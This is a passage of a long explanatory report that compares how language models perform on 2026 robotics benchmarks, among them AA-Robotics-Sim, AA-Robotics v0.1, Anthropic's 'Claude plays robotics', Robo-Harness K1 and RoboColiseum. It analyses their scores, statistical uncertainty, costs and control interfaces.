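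The laundry result may not last. Models had scored zero on the T-shirt task after 143 attempts, but a better model then raised that score.

### Why a dish is difficult

This doesn't explain why the dishwasher task is difficult, because a dish is rigid. The difficulty seems to come from gripping the dish and from where it has to go.

A plate is awkward to pick up because it lies flat with its edge close to the table, and three fingers have to get under it or pinch the rim. They also have to close with the right force. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that no existing dataset shows how best to grip a cup. A language model's training text surely includes the facts that plates are breakable and slippery when wet, but it includes much less about how many newtons a particular robot finger should apply to a plate's rim.

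Companies are now trying to collect this kind of knowledge. The humanoid in the MarketWatch reporter's home came from Tau, which is open about having human operators control its robots from its headquarters. Tau sells the cleaning cheaply because it also gathers training data in customers' homes. In a week, such a service could record far more experience than five practice episodes provide.

The rack also leaves the robot less room to work. A robot can approach an open-fronted shelf from many directions and put a box down almost anywhere. An ordinary dishwasher has a low opening with a door that folds down in front of it, which keeps the robot's feet away from the place it has to reach. The rack's prongs hold a plate upright, so the hand has to turn the plate from flat to vertical and lower it into a gap only slightly wider than the plate.

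This limits the robot's choice of posture. Many arm positions that would work over an open table would put the elbow through the dishwasher door or the forearm through the upper rack. Some foot positions may leave no usable posture, and the model then has to make the robot step to one side. If the only sign of the problem is an error message or an arm that stops short, the model could spend a long time adjusting the hand instead.

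Leaning forward causes more problems. Fung notes that an arm fixed in place can reach out without any risk of falling, while a humanoid may have to move its hips, legs and feet to stay stable. Leaning also moves the G1's camera, so the robot has to find the rack again just as its hand and the plate are likely to block the view. It then has to let go of the plate without catching it with a finger and pulling it over.

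量子位 describes a similar pattern in robot models generally. They tend to do well at simple grasping and placing, but their success rates fall clearly with complex contact, tools or soft objects. AA-Robotics-Sim fits this pattern only in part. The laundry is soft and the dishwasher involves complicated contact, but the conveyor also involves complicated contact, and Astra was perfect there. This may be because the conveyor brings the cart to the robot, so the robot can work in front of its body with a clear view and room for its elbows. If so, the difficulty of reaching into tight spaces would explain the dishwasher result better than contact alone. Moving the same dish rack onto an open table would be a simple test.

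### How certain the ranking is

A hundred episodes is a small sample, and the models' true success rates could be some way from the ones in the table. A common way to estimate how far is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true rates that would be compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of episodes completed, n is the number of episodes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 95% means that about 95% of intervals computed this way from many new samples would contain the true rate.

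Astra completed 61 of 100 episodes, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 70%. Fable completed 43 (34% to 53%) and Sol completed 41 (32% to 51%). Astra's lead over Fable is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points, so Astra is probably better at these tasks, though it isn't clear by how much. The two models' separate intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference is a better comparison because it is unlikely that Astra was very lucky and Fable very unlucky at once.

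Fable scored 2 points higher than Sol, but the interval for the difference runs from about 12 points in Sol's favour to 16 in Fable's, so they are effectively tied. Sol's narrow win over Fable on the physical arm therefore doesn't contradict the humanoid result.

The uncertainty is much larger for a single task. When a model succeeds every time, simpler formulas give a range from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that it can never fail. For ten successes in ten attempts, the lower end of the Wilson interval reduces to n ÷ (n + z²), or 10 ÷ 13.84, which is about 72%. A robot with a true success rate of 72% on the conveyor would still have about a 4% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

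Astra's perfect tasks were also picked out after the results were known. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a task will complete all ten episodes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so among many models and tasks, some perfect results are bound to come from models that sometimes fail. More attempts per task would help. According to 量子位, XDOF runs each of its 16 tasks 30 times per model, and 30 successes out of 30 would put the lower end of the interval at 89%.

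The intervals for the overall success rates are too wide in one respect. The formula assumes each of Astra's 100 episodes had the same 61% chance of success, but Astra nearly always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the laundry. If it repeated all ten tasks, its results on those five would hardly change, and most of the variation would come from the 50 episodes of the other five. Its total would therefore typically stay within about 7 successes of 61, rather than within 9 or 10.

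The shared practice files have the opposite effect, which could be larger. In the previous section's invented example, the success rate was 90% with good notes and 50% with poor ones. If notes mattered that much on every task, 100 episodes would give only about as much information as 37 independent ones. Astra's interval would widen to about 45–75% and Fable's to about 28–59%. The interval for Astra's lead would run from about −4 to 40 points, which includes zero.

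That is a pessimistic case. Notes can't have mattered that much for walking, which every model managed, or for laundry, which no model did. For the tasks in between, only repeating the whole procedure, including practice, would show how large the effect is.

The shared files matter most when interpreting the perfect scores. Ten correct abacus sums are good evidence that the files Astra wrote for the abacus work in new rooms, but much weaker evidence that Astra would write equally good files if it started over, because all ten episodes relied on a single attempt at writing them. Someone using the robot could accept this, since they could keep the files that worked and copy them to every machine.

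The results at the two extremes are more reliable. Nine models each practised walking separately, and all of them got the robot to reach its goal every time. Nine models also practised the laundry task, and none found a way to leave even one garment in the machine.

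## AA-Robotics v0.1: the October test on a physical robot arm

On 14 October 2026, six weeks before the humanoid benchmark, Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics v0.1, a smaller test on a real robot. Language models controlled an arm in the company's lab to attempt eight tabletop tasks. Artificial Analysis calls the test its first step in robotics.

For comparison, a person operating the arm took about 20 seconds per task, so the hardware was capable of the work.

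### An unfamiliar arm and no practice

The arm was a Hiwonder NexArm, which is open-source and comes as a kit. RobotShop's listing, *Hiwonder NexArm Open-Source ROS Robotic Arm VLA Embodied AI Kit*, advertises it for both VLAs and large general-purpose models. The arm has two controllers, a small computer (an NVIDIA board or a Raspberry Pi) and an ESP32, a cheap chip often used to control motors.

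Four cameras showed the model the table. A single image shows an object's direction but not its distance, because a small block nearby can look the same as a large one further away. With a second camera in a known position, a program can draw a line from each camera towards the object and calculate where the lines cross. More cameras also help when the arm blocks one of the views.

The models controlled the arm through HTTP, the system web browsers use to request pages. To get a camera image or move the arm, for example, a program sends a request to an address and receives a reply. This suits coding agents because they routinely write web requests and don't need to learn a special robotics library first.

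The models had no practice episodes with the arm, though, so they had to learn during the scored attempt how far the gripper opened and how accurately the arm moved to where their code sent it. The painting of the Golden Gate Bridge that Williams described, also made with a cheap arm, became impressive only on the fifth try.

Each company's models ran in that company's own coding agent harness. According to a report on the test by the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心), the scores were:

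| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 69.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 64.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 48.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 46.3 |

These models are older than the leaders of the humanoid benchmark. The higher arm scores mentioned earlier belong to GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

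Astra and Sol used the same harness, so the software around the model doesn't explain the difference between them. It could explain part of the difference between the GPT and Claude models. For instance, one harness might pass on camera images at a lower resolution. Running both groups in the same harness would show how much the harness matters.

Fable's last place is surprising given its results elsewhere. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the same scores for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on both of the company's main indices, 53 for general ability and 62 for programming. On the arm, they were 23 points apart, even though all the models controlled the robot by writing code.

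### Why Astra led with fewer completed tasks

Astra got full marks on four of the eight tasks and Sol on five. Astra still came first because it earned much more partial credit on the tasks it failed.

If the overall score is the plain average of eight task scores, Astra's 69.4 amounts to about 555 points out of 800. Its four completed tasks account for 400 of them, so it averaged about 39 points on the other four. Sol's 64.6 amounts to about 517 points. Its five completed tasks account for 500 of them, so it averaged fewer than 6 points on the other three.

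So Astra typically got more than a third of the way through a task it failed, by the company's measure, while Sol either finished or made almost no progress. If only completed tasks counted, Sol would have beaten Astra 62.5 to 50. Partial credit therefore decided first place in this test, though it didn't affect the order of the top three in the humanoid benchmark.

The ranking might have been different without one mistake on the tower task. Sol built the tower and then spoiled it. Sol earned a total of 17 points on its unfinished tasks, so the spoiled tower earned at most 17. If the tower would have earned full marks before the mistake, Sol could have scored at least 75 overall and taken first place by stopping then.

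The test has eight tasks, so each is worth 12.5 points. That is more than the gap between Astra and Sol (4.8 points) or between Sol and Gemini (9.3), so one fallen tower or lucky grasp can reorder the top three. Astra completed four of the eight tasks (Wilson interval 22% to 78%), and Sol completed five (31% to 86%). These intervals overlap too much for the test to show which of the two finishes more tasks in general.

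### Finished work that the robot undid

In another failure, the arm undid something that was already right, as happened with the tower. It pushed a toy back out of the frame it was supposed to be in.

A model writing ordinary software rarely has this problem, because it can check a program that has passed its tests without changing it. A robot that has just placed a block still has its fingers around the block, and it has to open them and move away without touching anything. If the model isn't sure that the block is in the right place, it may nudge the block, and each nudge could knock something over.

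The same risk exists in the humanoid benchmark, where four of the ten tasks require the robot to finish with its hands away or open. A robot that spoils a correct result before the end gets little or no credit for it, so knowing when to stop is worth a lot of points. One precaution would be to lift the gripper straight up after releasing an object, take a picture from a safe distance, and touch the object again only if the picture shows a clear fault.

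### Grasps that closed beside the object

The most basic failure was that the gripper often closed on the air next to the object. Synced reports that 45% of Astra's grasps succeeded, compared with 28% of Sol's.

A small error in reading an image can cause a miss. Suppose a camera is 60 cm from a block and the model misjudges the block's direction by 3 degrees. Its estimate of the block's position will be off by about 3 cm, which is enough for narrow fingers to close beside the block. The model also has to convert positions in the image into positions for the arm. If it gets the angle or location of a camera slightly wrong, every grasp based on that camera will miss in a similar way.

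A person who sees the gripper drifting to one side can steer it back while it is moving, but a language model normally looks only between movements. The model also needs information about the gripper's shape. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, models that weren't given a description of that shape struggled to work out how to position the gripper.

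Sol missed nearly three grasps out of four but still completed five tasks. A block on a table usually stays there after a miss, so the robot can try again. If every grasp had the same independent chance of success, Astra would need 2.2 attempts on average to pick something up and Sol would need 3.6. Within five attempts, Astra would succeed 95% of the time and Sol 81%.

| Grasp attempts allowed | Astra succeeds at least once | Sol succeeds at least once |
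|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 28% |
| 3 | 83% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% |

In practice the attempts are not independent. A model that has the position of a camera wrong will keep missing until it corrects the error, and may then hardly miss again. But the calculation does show why a model with a low grasp rate can complete a fair number of tasks, as long as a miss does no damage. On a real dining table, where a miss can tip over a glass, the same grasp rate would be a much bigger problem.

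Astra's better grasping may also be more informative than its narrow lead in the overall score. Each task needs at least one grasp and often several, so the grasp rates are probably based on many more events than the eight task results are.

### Half an hour per task

The models needed about half an hour per task, roughly 90 times as long as the person. They spent most of that time thinking. Astra spent about 20% of its time understanding the scene, 59% planning and 13% moving the arm.

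Faster models would therefore help a lot, but they alone would not bring Astra to a person's speed. If Astra could plan ten times as fast and nothing else changed, a half-hour task would still take 14 minutes. If it could understand the scene and plan instantly, the remaining 4 minutes of movement would still be about 12 times as long as the person needed for the whole task.

Astra needed about two attempts for every successful grasp, so missed grasps must account for some of the extra movement, but at most a factor of two. The rest may come from slow, cautious motions and from trying things out on an arm the model had never used. Practice could reduce that remainder, and it could also reduce the planning if the model saved and reused a working grasping program.

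The slowness doesn't seem to be specific to this arm or its motor. 华尔街见闻 reports that in RoboColiseum, where the robot is simulated, the full control system took 32.5 minutes on average in one set of experiments.

Toropov suggests experiments that combine control code written by a language model with a policy trained to go directly from camera images to movements. The language model could decide what to pick up and leave the last few centimetres to the faster policy. This would mainly help with missed grasps and slow movement, but it would also shorten planning if the model no longer had to work out every approach itself.

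### What a completed task costs

Astra cost $16.36 per task and Sol $1.93. If the company tried each task once, the price of a completed task follows from dividing the cost of all eight attempts by the number that succeeded:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $16.36 | $1.93 |
| Cost of eight tasks | $130.88 | $15.44 |
| Tasks with full marks | 4 | 5 |
| Cost per completed task | $32.72 | $3.09 |

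Sol's cost advantage doesn't depend on its one extra completed task, which could easily be luck. Even if Sol had completed only one of the eight tasks, that task would have cost $15.44, less than half of Astra's cost per completed task. Ranking the models by cost reverses their order by score, and the difference in cost is much larger than the difference in score.

A person paid $20 an hour earns about 11 cents in the 20 seconds that a task takes. One attempt costs about 17 times that amount with Sol and about 150 times with Astra. Neither figure includes the cost of the arm, the electricity or the person who puts the objects back for the next attempt.

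Running Astra on a task with the arm cost more than twice as much as running it on a programming task in Codex. Artificial Analysis reports that the programming tasks cost $7.09 each at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Part of the reason for the difference may be that a robot task involves many rounds of looking, thinking and moving. The harness normally resends the earlier record of the session in each round, including the pictures, so a long session costs more per round than a short one.

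Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, with a 90% discount on input that the system has recently processed and stored. In a hypothetical task with 80 rounds and a stored record averaging 100,000 tokens, the model would read 8 million stored tokens. That would cost $8 with the discount and $80 without it. New images and everything the model writes would add to the cost, so a task can cost $16 even if the model writes only a few short programs.

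Shorter sessions should therefore cost less, and some evidence suggests that they can. According to Toropov, GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per episode on Toloka's two-armed robot when it chose movements from camera images. The tasks and setup were different, so the lower cost doesn't prove that the method was more efficient, but it does show that having Astra control a robot doesn't always cost $16.

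A user could buy eight Sol attempts for the price of one Astra attempt. Running Sol eight times would make sense if failure does no harm and someone or something can tell whether an attempt succeeded. But at half an hour each, eight attempts would take four hours, and someone would have to reset the table between them.

### Why the arm and humanoid scores don't compare

GPT-6 Astra scored 69.4 on the arm and its successor scored 71.0 on the humanoid. The tests differ in almost every respect, so we can't infer from the scores whether controlling a whole humanoid is harder than controlling an arm, or whether a better model made up for a harder robot.

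| | AA-Robotics v0.1 | AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Physical NexArm | Simulated Unitree G1 |
| Tasks | 8, all on a table | 10, including walking |
| Practice | None | 5 episodes per task |
| Scored attempts per model | 8, if each task was tried once | 100 |
| Leader at release | GPT-6 Astra, 69.4 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 71.0 |

Some of these differences raise the humanoid score, such as the practice and the walking task that every model completed. Others lower it, such as having to move a whole body to reach a dishwasher rack. Calculating their net effect would require measuring each one separately.

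Comparing only models that took both tests removes one of the differences between the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on the arm and 71.0 on the humanoid, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 and 57.5, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 and 53.7. All three scored lower on the humanoid, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 4 points to 17. Both changes may be due more to the choice of tasks than to the robots. A 4-point gap on the arm equals about a third of one task, so that test may have been too small to separate the three models.

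Comparing versions of the same model on the arm is somewhat safer, if the company kept the tasks and scoring the same. Fable rose from 46.3 to 75 between versions 5.1 and 5.2, Sol from 64.6 to 78, and Astra from 69.4 to 79. Fable's gain of almost 29 points is equivalent to more than two full tasks. Luck could explain some of that gain, but it is less likely to explain why all three models improved.

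The most useful way to connect the two tests would be to build a simulated copy of the NexArm and its table. The same models could then do the same eight tasks in simulation and on the real arm, with and without practice. Any remaining difference in their scores would measure fairly directly how well simulator results carry over to a real robot.

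## Claude plays robotics: how the control interface changes the result

The arm and humanoid tests differ in too many ways to show how much of a score comes from the model. In a study that Anthropic published on 9 July 2026, Berman and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, giving the same models several ways to control the same robot.

"Claude plays robotics" tested twelve language models from five companies, half of them versions of Claude. In simulation, the models controlled some toy systems, a seven-joint robot arm, the four-legged, 12-joint Unitree Go2, and a 29-joint Unitree G1 like the one in AA-Robotics-Sim. A few models also controlled a real Go2. Every model received the same prompts, and most combinations of model and setting had 35 attempts.

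The strongest models in the study, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The study is more useful for showing how results differ between interfaces.

### Four ways to control a robot

| Interface | What the model produces | What moves the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | One low-level command at a time, such as a force on each joint | The model's own commands |
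| Code control | A Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program, without further help from the model |
| Reinforcement learning | A training setup for a new controller | The controller that comes out of the training |
| Policy control | High-level instructions, such as a walking speed | A ready-made controller |

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions in simulation, and training makes those that earned a high reward more likely. The language model has to write the formula for the reward, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a reward for keeping the head high might produce a robot that jumps and then falls.

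One of the toy systems was TwinFlipper, a new game in which pinball flippers keep a ball in the air. Almost all models did worse on the toy tasks when they trained a controller than when they wrote one in Python. GPT-5.4 did fairly poorly with the other interfaces but was the only model that consistently trained a good TwinFlipper controller, so testing it with only one interface would not have shown both results.

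### Results on the legged robots

With code control, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good programs but were far behind when controlling the motors directly. Under direct control, Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up.

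The humanoid was much harder. No model got the G1 to stand up from a collapsed position, whether it controlled the joints directly, wrote a program or had four hours to train a controller. Newer versions of Claude were better at keeping the robot balanced when it started upright.

For policy control, the researchers gave the Go2 a ready-made walking controller. The model set only the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and it regularly received a picture from the front camera. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored about 40. The models could find and approach a visible target, but they often lost track of where the robot was. On the real Go2, no model completed a loop around an office corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and made the robot charge at the door until someone stopped it.

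One of the eleven tasks also tested whether practice helps. The model received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write all its commands in advance, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while the Opus models needed several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a trial after 20 practice runs. The five practice episodes in AA-Robotics-Sim therefore plausibly help with short procedures, but more practice alone may not be enough for the harder tasks.

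A model can look good at robotics when the robot's own software handles the hard part, as in Anthropic's other robot dog experiment, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). Opus 4.7 connected to the dog's sensors and wrote programs to control it. It finished four tasks in under ten minutes, while a team of people helped by an older Claude took about three hours. It still couldn't get the dog to nudge a beach ball back to the start. Ilie and colleagues note that none of these tasks involved low-level control.

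### Results on the arm

The arm had to do kitchen tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model made 200 attempts. When the models specified every movement of the hand themselves, their success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes.

AA-Robotics-Sim then added MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, which proposed each movement. The language model could accept, change or replace the proposal. Every language model did much better than before, but worse than MolmoAct on its own. Mythos Preview fell behind Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often overruled proposals that would have worked.

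The same willingness to overrule MolmoAct helped Mythos Preview on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all. Mythos Preview was the only model that solved a significant portion of them. So whether it supervised better than Opus depended on how good MolmoAct's proposals were.

### Why the level of command matters

A language model is too slow to keep a robot upright. If a controller corrected a humanoid's balance 50 times a second, it would make 250 corrections during a 5-second model call.

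To see why this matters, treat the robot as a rigid pole with its weight 0.7 metres above the floor. If nothing corrects a small lean, it grows roughly like this:

lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t ÷ √(h/g))

Here h is the height of the weight, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. With h = 0.7 metres, the square root is about 0.27 seconds. A lean of 1 degree then develops as follows:

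| Time without a correction | Lean |
|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 1.003° |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.3° |
| 1 second | 21° |

The lean is always about 1 degree when the fast controller corrects it, so a slight push from the ankles is enough. Without corrections, the robot is on the floor after about 1.5 seconds. The model's answer describes how to correct the lean the robot had 5 seconds before the answer arrived.

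Five seconds is also fairly optimistic. Berman and colleagues report that calls without extended reasoning usually took 2 to 8 seconds for text only and 5 to 15 seconds with one or two images. At high reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds, sometimes up to three minutes.

With policy control, the same delay does much less harm. If the model sends a command to walk one metre and stop, the controller keeps the robot upright while the model generates the next one. The wait makes the task take longer, but it is dangerous only if something moves into the robot's path. An arm bolted to a table can also wait, so the simulator kept running between model calls in the arm tests.

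But response time can't be the whole explanation. When models controlled the humanoid directly, the researchers paused the simulator during each response, so the robot never fell while waiting, yet it still never stood up.

Low-level control also requires many more decisions. At 50 a second, thirty seconds of walking takes 1,500. If 99.9% of them were good enough and a single bad one made the robot fall, it would stay up only 22% of the time (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰). With ten high-level commands, a model that got only 99% right would finish about 90% of the time. Real robots can recover from many bad commands, so 22% is too pessimistic, but low-level control still gives a model far more chances to make a mistake.

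The ready-made controller also incorporates what its developers worked out about the robot, including how heavy the legs are, how strongly each motor can push and how the feet should meet the floor. A language model that sets the joint forces has to work all this out from a few numbers and pictures.

The problem extends beyond walking. According to The Decoder, Nvidia and three universities tested twelve leading models on robot programming in CaP-X, and none matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt.

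### Better measurements instead of a better model

Some of the largest improvements in Anthropic's study came from simple tools. For the arm, the researchers added a small red X to the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X and query what object was under it and how far away that object was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. On the Go2, a compass reading in degrees helped every model they tried it with. Showing distances as colours over the whole image made little difference, perhaps because the models still had to convert the colours into numbers.

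Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Harness K1*, took this idea much further. Their system, K1, sits between a language model and a robot and offers measurements as tools. The model can ask K1 to:

- find an object from a description and outline it in the image;
- measure how far a point is from the camera or the gripper;
- keep track of a point after the robot or the object has moved;
- suggest up to three ways to grasp an object.

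The distance tool uses a depth camera, which records how far away each pixel is. In a simplified form, the sideways position of an object is:

sideways position = (pixels from the image centre ÷ focal length in pixels) × depth

If an apple is 60 cm away and appears 60 pixels to the right of the image centre, and the focal length is 300 pixels, the apple is 12 cm to the right of the camera's axis. A model that has only the colour image and guesses that the apple is 75 cm away would get 15 cm, and the gripper would close beside the apple. K1 does this calculation in three dimensions and converts the result into the robot's coordinates. The model still has to decide which object to pick up, where to move it and what to do after a failure.

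The researchers tested K1 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that moves the objects or changes the task so that a robot can't succeed by repeating memorised movements. Their headline figures are 77.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash with K1, 61.1% for GPT-6 Astra with colour images only, and 88.9% for Astra with K1. These are the percentages that 14, 11 and 16 successes out of 18 would give, so they probably come from a small comparison. The paper's detailed results, with 60 matched attempts per system, are somewhat different:

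| Model | Colour images only | With K1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 93.3% |

The improvement from K1 is very unlikely to be luck. Gemini's result changed in 35 of the 60 cases, and K1 was better in 34 of them. If the two interfaces were equally good, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 2 in a billion. For Astra, K1 was better in 20 cases and worse in two.

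It is less certain that Gemini with K1 beats Astra without it. Gemini succeeded 43 times and Astra 38, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 points in Astra's favour to 25 in Gemini's. But Gemini succeeded only 10 times without K1, so better tools were enough to bring a much weaker model level with Astra.

Astra scored 63.3% with colour images, while the best model in Anthropic's earlier study scored 5.5% on similar tasks. Better models probably explain much of the increase, but the interface was also easier because Astra could name a target for the hand and let software fill in the smaller steps.

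### What else K1 changed

K1 and the colour-only interface differ in their movement commands and memory as well as their measurements. They also differ in what happens when a model reports that it has finished. With K1, the simulator checks, and the model can continue if the task isn't complete. With the colour-only interface, a wrong report ends the attempt, which happened in 17 of Gemini's 50 failures.

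Li and colleagues separated the two main changes in a test with Gemini on 30 LIBERO-PRO cases:

| Measurement tools | Check at the end | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | No | 9 |
| Yes | Yes | 21 |

The check alone made almost no difference, because a model that can't tell where the bowl is gains little from trying again. When the model also had good measurements, the check more than doubled the number of successes. A robot in a home has no simulator to confirm that a job is complete, so a person or another program would have to check. K1 completed eight of nine trials on a real arm, compared with one of nine for a simpler interface, but in one trial the model had outside help with judging completion and using the gripper.

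The extra measurements also took time. Astra averaged 46 model calls and 7.3 minutes per attempt with K1, compared with 25 calls and 4.5 minutes without it. The simulated robot had at most one minute to move, because each attempt allowed 1,200 control steps at 20 a second.

K1 was much less effective on a robot with a moving base. Gemini completed 22% of 240 attempts at kitchen tasks. It moved an object from the counter to the sink in eight of ten attempts and from a cabinet to the counter in five of ten, but never from the counter to a cabinet. It also failed all 20 attempts to put something into a microwave or take it out. This fits the idea that dishwashers are difficult because the robot has to reach into a confined space, a problem that knowing the rack's exact position doesn't solve.

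### What this means for AA-Robotics-Sim

Berman and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to cover the access a model gets as well as the model, because even a minor change to its tools or commands can greatly alter what it can do. A score in AA-Robotics-Sim therefore measures the combination of a language model, a coding agent harness and a robot interface.

Walking shows the interface's effect most clearly, because a ready-made controller almost certainly handled the balance and footwork. To measure how much this left for the models to do, Artificial Analysis could run a short hand-written program that steers towards the goal and around the packages. If the program also succeeded every time when it had to find the goal from camera images, the walking task would hardly test a model.

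No model got any laundry into the washing machine with the commands it had, but a tool that suggests grasps might change that. The models could write some tools for themselves during practice, but they couldn't easily replace K1's tools, which rely on depth cameras and separate neural networks for finding objects and proposing grasps.

The comparison can arguably still be fair if every model has the same robot, tasks and commands. A good controller then helps them all, and the remaining differences come from the models and their harnesses. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) takes this approach with ten LIBERO tasks. The models use one fixed set of tools, receive two small camera images and the robot's state at each step, and have at most 80 calls per attempt.

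I think this reply is right about comparisons within one benchmark.

The ranking of the models, and the gaps between them, may differ with another interface. Astra led Gemini by 47 points with colour images only and by 22 with K1. GPT-5.4 went from fairly weak to best when the task was to train a TwinFlipper controller.

An interface can also make a task useless for comparing models. All the models succeeded at walking, where the interface did nearly everything, and all failed when the G1 had to stand up, where it did too little. Running the top three models again with depth measurements and grasp suggestions would show whether Astra's 13.5-point lead over Fable depends on the current commands.

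## RoboColiseum: language models compared with a dedicated robot model

On 20 October 2026, the simulation platform RoboColiseum published a test in which four language models controlled a robot through the same interface. It listed their scores next to those of dedicated robot models, which neither of Artificial Analysis's tests had included. The highest-scoring language model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 76.28 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99. Paimon, a dedicated model, scored 77.54.

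These totals are nearly equal, but the best language models were better at choosing the right object and working out where it belonged, while Paimon was much better at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

### Who runs the platform

RoboColiseum opened on 14 August 2026. According to 机器之心's *具身智能仿真「竞技场」RoboColiseum来了* (2026), developers keep their model on their own computers, connect it to the simulator and can get a score within 30 minutes. The platform had 78 tasks in four tracks:

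- Instruction following: finding an object from a description of its colour, number, category or use.
- Spatial reasoning: placing one object to the left of another, ordering blocks by size or stacking them.
- Robustness: doing a task after a change in the lighting, the camera, the robot's starting position or the wording.
- General manipulation: jobs with several steps, such as opening doors, pouring, scooping and sorting packages.

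The platform has close ties to AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists Maoqing Yao as one of its two corresponding authors. 董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, identifies Yao as a partner at AgiBot and head of its robot AI business. AgiBot's own benchmark, Genie Sim, has nearly the same four categories.

AgiBot develops dedicated models, so it benefits if people believe robots need them. But it also sells robots, which would become more useful if any language model could control them. The published results don't clearly favour either interest, since each kind of model won some tracks.

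Yin and colleagues compared simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task and found a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is good evidence that tasks that are hard in the simulator are also hard in reality. It is weaker evidence for the ranking of models with close scores, because two models 1 point apart could easily rank in the opposite order on a real robot without changing the correlation much.

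(A different project with almost the same name, *RoboColosseum* (2026), tests models on real robots and counts Hugging Face among its founders.)

### Four language models with the same controls

The language models all used Agent2Act, a framework that passes them observations. The model chooses a target for the next movement, and Agent2Act checks the target, converts it into robot commands and reports what happened. The models had the same scenes and instructions, without extra hints for particular tasks. Using one framework avoids a problem with the October arm test, where each company's models ran in a different harness.

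机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) gives these overall scores:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Dedicated | 77.54 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Dedicated | 76.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Language model | 76.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Language model | 75.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model | 70.91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Language model | 66.86 |

Gemini ranked last partly because of its settings. The other three language models ran at high reasoning effort, but Gemini ran at medium because it responded too slowly at high effort for a large test.

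Opus, Astra and Sol scored higher than the best listed dedicated model on instruction following and spatial reasoning. On general manipulation, the four language models scored between 38.79 and 46.70, below the listed dedicated models' range of 63.20 to 66.13.

The general manipulation track, where Opus scored 46.70, decided who came first. If the overall score is a plain average of the four tracks, Opus averaged about 86 on the other three and Paimon about 82. Opus would then have scored about 80 overall, almost 3 points ahead of Paimon, if it had matched the lowest score by a dedicated robot model on general manipulation.

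### Knowing what a pot is and knowing how to hold it

In one general manipulation task, the robot has to carry a pot with both hands. Astra recognised the pot but approached it with its grippers at awkward angles. In a separate trial that didn't count towards the ranking, the researchers told Astra how to grasp the pot, and it then lined up with the handles and held the pot steadily.

So Astra could make the movements but hadn't worked out which ones to make. This kind of failure seems fairly easy to fix, because a person can write the advice once and reuse it. A model in AA-Robotics-Sim could write such advice for itself during practice.

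Advice didn't help with every task. Astra fitted a round block into a hole but couldn't line up the plug with the socket to charge a phone. 华尔街见闻 reports the same trouble with a network cable. With a pair of humanlike hands, Astra could set the angles of all 20 finger joints in each hand, but it never got a stable grip on a bowl, even after the researchers gave it the positions and shapes of the fingers and palm.

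The dishwasher task also involves handling dishes with robot hands. If Astra can't hold a bowl even when it has the position of every finger, the cramped space inside the dishwasher may only partly explain why so few dishes reached the rack.

The researchers also connected Astra to a real two-armed robot. Astra could pick up, place and stack objects without depth measurements, though slowly. When it tried to fold a towel, it kept closing the grippers on nothing. It succeeded after the researchers added depth measurements, but they had also changed some of the instructions, so depth may not be the only reason. In a longer clothes-folding task, Astra caught a corner of the fabric but still failed.

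### Bad images

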